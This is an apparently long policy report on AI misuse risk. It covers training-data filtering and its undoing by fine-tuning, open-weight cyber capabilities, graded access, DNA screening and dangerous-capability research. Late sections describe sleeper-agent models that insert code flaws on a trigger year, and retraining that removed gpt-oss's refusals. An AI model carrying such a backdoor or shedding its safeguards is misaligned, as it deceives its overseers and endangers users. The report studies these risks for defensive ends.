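After filtering, a model can still learn some medicine from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) uses the removed documents as a further defence. It applies gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by changing the model's parameters to make the actual next token less probable. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the text. Then, once every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed documents.

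They counted how many tokens of papers from PubMed, a medical research database, each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the counts in millions. RMU here means unlearning applied to a model that already had the document filter.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
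|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. The other methods barely improved as the models grew. The results are not strictly comparable across sizes, since Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting and a heavier token filter for the largest models to keep general performance comparable. They also pretrained each model only once. The loss of other knowledge was modest, with biology falling somewhat more than under document filtering alone and general knowledge falling a little.

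Their experiments also show that a model's ignorance at the end of training does not reliably predict how long the ignorance will last. At 1,030 million parameters, the model with RMU did worse on medical questions than the one with suppression, yet it needed only 0.15 million tokens to recover. When Glarou and Jaggi let normal training and suppression share the running averages that the training software keeps of past updates, the models looked far worse at medicine. Nearly all of the extra damage vanished within the first few steps of an attack, however, and their performance in biology had suffered badly. A test that only measures whether a model can answer dangerous questions would have favoured the weaker method in both cases.

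Every model in the study caught up with the unfiltered one after training on a small amount of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 1.6 million words, or some 15 to 20 books, and about 0.010 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. One book was enough for models that had only been filtered. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one until the end of the attack, but the token-filtered model ended up level with it.

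### Why the token counts are not comparable

Document filtering seems to have withstood 300 million tokens in one study and 100,000 in another, but most of this 3,000-fold difference comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 300 million tokens, when their filtered models were still behind, so their figure is a lower bound. Glarou and Jaggi's figures are the points where each model caught up. The two papers also measured catching up differently. *Deep Ignorance* used scores on exam questions, while *DETER* used the average error in predicting medical papers. A model can probably reduce that error quickly by learning the vocabulary and layout of a medical abstract, well before it could pass an exam.

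The 300 million tokens also appear to include every paper twice, because the attack made two passes through the collection. The models also had very different amounts of pretraining, 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and about 20 billion for the model whose suppression was undone. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.055 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, and the one that undid suppression used 0.010 per cent. The gap between 300 million and 2.09 million is more than 140-fold in raw tokens but about fivefold as a share of pretraining.

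The two studies also covered different subjects. Medicine is everywhere on the web, so a document filter misses much of it, whereas the biology in WMDP-Bio is concentrated in a few specialist papers. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after training, while Rathi and Radford found their document filter only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU.

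The rankings within each study are more reliable than the absolute numbers. In all three, intervening during pretraining worked better than intervening afterwards, though in *DETER*, adding RMU to a filtered model worked slightly better than filtering alone. None of the researchers measured how long a real attacker would need to recover the capability, or whether the attacker could then do anything harmful with the model.

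### Whether a model must know what it refuses

One objection to filtering training data is that a model may behave worse if it is ignorant of a harm, just as a person who has never heard of a scam may not know to refuse to take part in one. Some research on toxic language supports this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2024) and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) found that models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining could be harder to train to handle it properly afterwards. On this view, developers should let a model learn what abuse looks like and then teach it not to be abusive.

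Rathi and Radford got the opposite result for medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

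They explain the difference by what the model has to recognise. Toxic text combines familiar words in unpleasant ways, so a model needs experience of such combinations to spot it. Medical text consists largely of unfamiliar words for a model that has never learned medicine, so the model only has to learn to refuse when it meets something strange. To check this, they tested whether the filtered models could tell neurology from infectious disease, two fields of medicine, and found that they did much worse than the unfiltered model.

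O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to bad material helps with propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or eagerness to comply. They don't expect it to help with facts that appear in only a small share of documents, which a model either learned or did not. In their tests, filtering toxic text gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning. The distinction fits both sets of results, though they present it as speculation and nobody has tested it directly.

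If this is right, developers can filter out pathogen knowledge and still train refusals, but they have less control over which questions the model refuses. If the filter removed knowledge of both how to make a virus more transmissible and how to treat the disease, a model that recognises only that a question is unfamiliar cannot refuse the first and answer the second. This most affects virology students and vaccine researchers, whom restriction already inconveniences most. Ordinary users also still need the model to refuse, because a filtered model that tries to answer may make something up. A reply from one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models said that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

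### Viruses left out of a biology model

Developers have already tried filtering the training data of a genetic model. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. Evo 2 then made poor predictions about these viruses, as its developers intended.

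Genomic data is much easier to label than web text, because databases record which organism a genome came from. But the excluded data is also easy to get back, because the genomes of many human viruses are public. An attacker therefore avoids the work of assembling specialist text that O'Brien and colleagues count on as a barrier.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore capabilities that filtering was meant to keep out. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and the model became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also showed a weak ability to identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, although it had not been trained on that virus. It scored about 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is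 perfect. Filtering had delayed the capability without preventing it, but the fine-tuned model was still well short of a tool for designing a pathogen.

### Larger models and skills that overlap

The text experiments all used small models and harmless subjects. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that developers with enough computing power for pretraining could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Companies that train the largest models have reported conflicting results. O'Brien notes that Anthropic in 2025 reported findings similar to his own, and that OpenAI reported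 negative ones.

A reader who replied to O'Brien's original announcement argued that a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry, and that the only way to stop it would be to weaken the reasoning that makes it useful. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to settle this. The objection matters more every year, as models get better at solving problems they haven't seen before.

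Hacking is the hardest capability to keep out of a model because it shares so many skills with ordinary programming. To repair a flaw in a program, a model must understand the flaw, and that understanding is also most of what it needs to exploit it. A model can also learn this skill by practice. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding, and many of those tasks involve finding out why software malfunctions. Filtering only the training text would not prevent a model from learning the skill this way.

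Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company found hacking material in the text for the middle phase of training and in the reinforcement-learning tasks, and removed it from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures.

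The reduction is about a tenth, and no outsider has verified it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model still beat its predecessor on the test. Moonshot concedes that the model can identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026). Its stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and a model can meet that aim while being very good at hacking.

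The American standards agency NIST tested the predecessor, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, although the simulation had no defenders fighting back. Moonshot planned to publish the new model's weights by 4 November, after which anyone could fine-tune the model on the material the company had removed.

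O'Brien still thinks it is worth finding out whether developers can separate hacking from ordinary programming. He had also expected it to be difficult to separate dangerous biology from the rest of biology. Besides the risk of misuse, he argues that a model that knows little about breaking into systems should be easier to contain, because many proposed methods for controlling AI systems are a kind of computer security. He points out that without filtering, developers will train future models on the detailed published accounts of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

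## Whether defences can be built before a capability spreads

Filtering a model's training data and keeping the model private both give defenders more time. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the delay lasts and how long each defence takes to build.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

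In July, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. On a network with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

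AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, compared with six months behind on its tests of overall ability.

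All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, and the newest closed model may stay ahead for more or less time than that. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and the usual eight-month lag that Ee and Kraprayoon cited would have put comparable open models in December. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August. It first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the weights were public by mid-September. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) state that models as capable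 as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They compare the models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's broader index of hacking tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be older than Mythos. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the American leaders at writing exploits. An open model can therefore match the frontier on one test and trail it on most others, which is little reassurance if that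 one test measures the skill an attacker needs.

Most defenders also had less time than the lag suggests. Anthropic's first partners were already using Mythos in March, so they had five or six months before GLM-5.3 was public. About 150 organisations joined on 2 June and had roughly three months. The American government blocked worldwide access to Mythos for part of June, which shortened both periods. Everyone else got a comparable model only when attackers did.

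### Defences that take weeks and defences that take years

A few weeks may be enough to build defences for some software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and could use Mythos privately to find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and resilient infrastructure take far longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that a government that waits for a model with dangerous biological abilities before preparing will have started too late.

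Most organisations depend on software they did not write, and some can defend themselves faster than others. In December Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published a list of steps to take immediately, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. They include disconnecting services that do not need the internet, fixing flaws "within hours, not days", testing backups, and taking offline any old system that nobody can patch or monitor. A well-run company could do most of this in a few months, but a hospital whose scanners run on an old operating system may not be able to take them offline at all. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, which suggests that organisations had failed to follow it for reasons other than lack of warning.

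He was responding to an AISI test that shows how quickly the attacks that defences must stop are improving. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with much stronger protection than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

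AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could break into any well-protected organisation or escape a capable security team. But if open models trail GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by the four to seven months that AISI measured, one would reach this level between January and April 2027. An organisation that began preparing in December for attackers like those of April 2026 would then be underprepared.

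### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Because biological defences take so long, governments have to start on them before they are sure that AI makes an attack easier. Uplift trials, which test this, are the most direct evidence available. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of the process for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

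*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the models made no significant difference to completion, although the group with AI got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. If the two groups were of equal size, the percentages mean that about four people completed the work with AI and five without. Those numbers are too small to rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

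The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which can run long tasks by themselves and check their own work. Its timing is also a problem for using such trials as an early warning. If open models were three or four months behind, some of them had matched the models in the trial by the end of 2025. If Hong and colleagues had found a large uplift, the capability would probably have been freely available before they published.

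A 2026 study described by Chan and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity tasks done entirely on a computer. The same ratio for the laboratory trial is about 0.8. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly because the tasks are so different, but they think the evidence as a whole shows that AI helps more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

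How long that will remain true is in dispute. One analysis argues that trials like the one by Hong and colleagues understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people suppose. It also argues that current models can accurately guide someone through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, though accurate guidance does not prove that a novice could follow it. Laboratory robots could also weaken the barrier. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot correctly assembled pieces of DNA from instructions that an OpenAI model had written.

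Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues suspect that people with a few years of university biology gain more from a model's help, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. On a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. A trial of complete beginners does not measure how much that advice would help someone who can already culture cells.

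### Screening orders for DNA

A molecule designed on a computer still has to be physically made, and Chan and colleagues call the manufacture of DNA a critical control point. Control at this stage matters more because the design tools often can no longer be restricted. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

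Screening software has mostly worked by comparing each DNA order with a list of known dangerous sequences. But many different sequences can produce proteins with the same shape and effect, and AI design tools are good at finding them. A redesigned toxin might therefore not resemble anything on the list.

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used freely available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. Four screening programs of the kind DNA suppliers use did not reliably catch the variants. The researchers worked with the programs' makers on a patch, after which the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants that the team considered most likely to work like the originals.

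The researchers did all of this on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been poisonous. They also tested only redesigned versions of known proteins. A harmful protein designed from scratch could be harder to recognise, because there would be no original to compare it with. The importance of the 3 per cent depends partly on what a supplier does after an alarm. A person who orders many variants in the hope that one gets through will set off dozens of alarms first, but this helps only if someone investigates them.

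Screening is the biological defence most like software patching, because its makers can improve it much faster than a vaccine can be developed. It may need constant updating, because on a benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert at getting designs past screening. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes putting an AI model inside the production process, where it could stop a machine that was making a toxin gene. That would also help with benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. The proposal has not yet been trialled.

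### What early access to Mythos achieved

Cybersecurity offers better evidence on whether a head start helps defenders, because public databases record most flaws that companies disclose and often show whether attackers used them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to study Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic and 11 other companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were the launch partners with access to the model. IBM joined in May. The partners could use it on their own code and on open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. Mosk compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not join because Anthropic does not serve companies under Chinese control. He compared how disclosures changed in the two groups after the launch,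 which isolates the effect of Mythos only if the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. When he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which supports that assumption.

The firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to issue fixes. According to a summary of Mosk's paper in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the gain falls to about 40 per cent when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure may better reflect what Mythos added, since those firms, unlike the Chinese firms, could use the strongest public American models. But that comparison covers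 only the first two months, because it stops in May, before the later partners joined.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Compared with large firms outside China, the share also fell, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm goes from 29 disclosures a month to 65 and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls by 55 per cent although nobody has prevented an attack. Most of the decline could therefore come from the rise in disclosures.

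Mosk infers that Mythos found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. This is plausible, and closing them early may have prevented later attacks. The records do not yet show fewer attacks. They also end on 28 October, so most of the flaws that Mosk could follow for a month appeared before attackers had GLM-5.3.

Early access to Mythos also changed what independent researchers did. These researchers find many software flaws, and companies pay them for each valid report. They did not have Mythos, and after the launch they were competing with company teams that did. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Firms without Mythos therefore gained some help that Anthropic had not planned, though Mosk stresses that the restricted release still left a security gap between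 firms in different countries. The gap also affects people outside China who use Chinese products.

### Flaws found, fixed and still open

Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mosk notes that the partners had not yet disclosed most of these flaws when Anthropic announced the figure a month after the launch. His data also do not show whether users installed the fixes that companies issued.

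Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it points to the flaw before users have received the fix. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examines this delay for Firefox, which is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship a fix to users after writing it. Companies typically take weeks or months to repair flaws in their own systems. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

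More disclosures therefore mean more fixes for everyone else to install, and attackers now have an open model that can study those fixes. A run of serious disclosures in October led people to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Weeks earlier he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open model from the start. By the end of October he was less comfortable with the word "fine", but still saw "an acceleration" of existing risk rather than a disaster. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the victim still has to visit the attacker's website.

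His argument is reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions about Mythos. It is weaker evidence of how much the head start helped, because by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the largest software makers had spent months using Mythos on their code. Nobody can observe what would have happened if attackers had received an equivalent model in April.

### OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in dividing access into levels. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI plans to loosen safeguards for approved customers through a programme called Daybreak. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected customers in a tier called Daybreak Red, and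 said that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were using it. The announcement gives no count of flaws fixed, and OpenAI's programme is not backed by a study comparable to Mosk's.

A restricted tier is only worth having if its models are better than those attackers can download. According to Mediafax, citing WIRED, the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The restricted model's lead was larger on the harder network, where it achieved 27 of 31 objectives against DeepSeek's 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. A small company that OpenAI has not approved can therefore test its own systems cheaply with nearly the same ability, but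 attackers can use the open model just as cheaply.

### Matching credentials to subjects

Daybreak and Glasswing approve organisations. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking individual users, and only when they ask about certain subjects. The developer would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials that each one requires. A classifier would check whether the model's answer falls into a category. If it does and the user lacks the credentials, the model would stop and explain how to obtain them. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

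Wybitul suggests starting with two levels of access. Ordinary programming and general questions would be open to everyone. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced hacking would require an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised at the institution. When the classifier's result was uncertain, the model would answer, but the developer would keep more detailed logs and review the exchange later.

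The scheme partly helps against attackers who split a plan into harmless-looking questions. Questions about how antibodies recognise a virus may each be innocent, but they all concern virology, so an unverified user would face the same barrier every time. The scheme does much less against phishing, which involves no specialised subject.

The classifier is the weak point because a small, fast one may miss content that the larger model can interpret. Wybitul suggests building the check into the model. During training, examples from a risk category would update only a small separate module. This module would switch on whenever a task required that knowledge, revealing that a restricted subject had come up. Researchers have tried this technique, called gradient routing, on smaller models, and Wybitul says it still needs testing on large ones.

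False alarms could also be common even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns advanced virology, and the classifier catches all of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would flag 1,000 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about ten in every eleven requests for credentials would go to people asking about something else.

Wybitul concedes that the scheme raises privacy concerns and would give people unequal access. Mosk's data suggest that unequal access could be a large problem in cybersecurity, since people credited without a named employer found 52.6 per cent of the flaws he studied. A rule based on institutional email would shut out many of them, unless developers also accepted a record of past discoveries. Amateur biologists, students at institutions that the verifier does not recognise, and anyone in a country that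 the developer does not serve would have the same difficulty. So would a company under attack that had not applied in advance, as Hugging Face found when commercial models blocked its investigation in July.

Credentials do not show what someone intends. Chan and colleagues single out insiders, who hold legitimate positions and can pass every check, as a distinct danger. A developer that relies on credentials therefore still has to watch what approved users do.

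### Five biological cases and the experts who disagreed

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases involving biology, at least three of them about viruses. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now and has long opposed risky virus research, collected reactions to the report. His account is partisan, but it includes a wide range of opinions from people who had read about the same cases.

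Kristian Andersen, a prominent biologist, described work in the report as basic research. Wain-Hobson objects that one case involved experiments to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, which American federal grants may not fund. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing in the examples that required AI. He added that AI puts the methods within reach of more people, and that there is a very real risk of it finding new ways to make viruses more virulent. Eloit's first point is about marginal risk and is compatible with his second.

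Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report whether any of the research belonged to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and whether the country had an active programme. A developer that sees only conversations has none of this information. Narayanan and Kapoor would look at a user's whole history, but in biology even that may not be enough to tell.

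Wain-Hobson thinks the experts overlooked the most telling fact, that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get round the safeguards. This gives Anthropic good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to do harm. Anthropic does not offer its models in China or Russia, so an ordinary scientist in either country would have to disguise their location to use them. Verified access would make concealment easier to interpret, since honest researchers would have another way to use the models, but only if the developer accepted applicants from those countries.

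The experts also disagreed about who should decide. One academic interviewed by *Science* worried that a company could judge a line of research too dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson replies that academics have a poor record of policing themselves, and expects them to disagree for so long that any consensus would come too late. Neither side proposes that developers refer such cases to an outside body that could ask for the information Koblentz wants.

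Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that current chatbots do not greatly change the threat from biological weapons, though models that specialise in biology might. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that none of the cases was evidence of an imminent attack. He was concerned that AI is speeding up biology while the United States depends on foreign raw materials for drugs and vaccines, and while public trust in health agencies is falling. Repairing those weaknesses would take years, far longer than the minutes Anthropic needs to close an account.

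Developers cannot monitor what people ask open-weight models running on private machines. CAISI found that one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison.

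## The argument over deliberately exploring dangerous capabilities

CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 covers how often the model refuses questions about biology. It doesn't show how useful the answers would be to an attacker, or how much more useful they might become if the attacker trained the model further. To find that out, someone has to try to make the model dangerous. Supporters of this work think defenders need to learn what models can do before attackers do, while opponents think the work itself creates part of the danger.

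### Five activities under one name

Arguments about "dangerous capability research" often run together activities that carry very different risks. There are at least five:

1. Watching: researchers read what a model produces in ordinary use. Anthropic found its five biology cases this way.
2. Guarded testing: testers set the model dangerous tasks with its refusals and filters on, as a member of the public would meet it.
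3. Unguarded testing: testers set the same tasks with the safeguards off, as AISI did on its Zero Energy network.
4. Worst-case training: researchers train the model further, to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.
5. Building in a harmful trait: researchers create a model that deceives or sabotages, in order to study it.

Unguarded testing measures a capability that the model already has, whereas worst-case training and building in a harmful trait both create a new model, which an attacker might well prefer to the original.

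The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and six other researchers drafted this list of research priorities for a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. They consider it necessary to elicit and assess dangerous capabilities, and think a company or country that finds a global danger in a new system may want to tell others. But they say methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them", could be sensitive to share. They don't discourage the work itself, and in the same passage they ask for more reliable ways to bring out harmful capabilities.

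The line is also blurred in practice. Giving a model a web browser and a hundred attempts involves no training, but it may raise the model's score more than retraining would.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models and reported what happened when its researchers tried to make the larger one dangerous. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can retrain an open model, so its refusals are a poor guide to the harm it could do.

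OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve a public model but not train one like it from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made one version that no longer refused requests and others that were as capable as they could make them at biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

Retraining easily cut the refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one biology test, made up of open questions about making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the rough 20 per cent benchmark that OpenAI uses for human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. The retrained model was still well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after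 extra training on that skill.

The model's hacking ability barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

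The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four more tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped run, the two models were about level on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" for biology or hacking. Another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk and released it.

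OpenAI had an interest in that answer, and the study could err in either direction. The researchers did not retrain the competing open models, which probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they concede that they may have fallen short of the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The estimate also reflects the methods of mid-2025, and anyone can still download the model and apply newer ones.

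### Models built to misbehave

Worst-case training shows what an attacker could make a model do. Other work addresses the worry that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Because this behaviour may be rare or well hidden in current systems, some researchers create it on purpose, on a small scale. They call the resulting models "model organisms" of misalignment, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

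In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers described language models they called sleeper agents, which wrote sound computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The team tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden behaviour like this, and found that it did not. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their cue more exactly, which hid the problem better. In a follow-up that spring, Anthropic researchers found that a simple detector reading a model's internal activity could usually identify when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

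The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. It does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself, and when it does, it may be harder to detect than behaviour that researchers have installed.

Critics say that a failure staged in a weak model is evidence only about weak models, and that sceptics will notice this. Defenders reply that most machine-learning researchers would be impressed by a weak AI that behaved well for a long time and then overpowered a weak overseer, and that it would also give researchers a real example on which to practise detection and repair. They seem right about the practice, but how persuasive such a demonstration is depends on how naturally the failure arose, and sleeper agents are among the more artificial examples.

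### Forty thousand predicted poisons

The MegaSyn drug-discovery case, which Anderljung and Hazell use to argue for restriction, is also a well-known example of people deliberately looking for the worst a model could do. It began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company to its 2021 conference to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, such invitations often prompt speakers to think about misuse of their own work.

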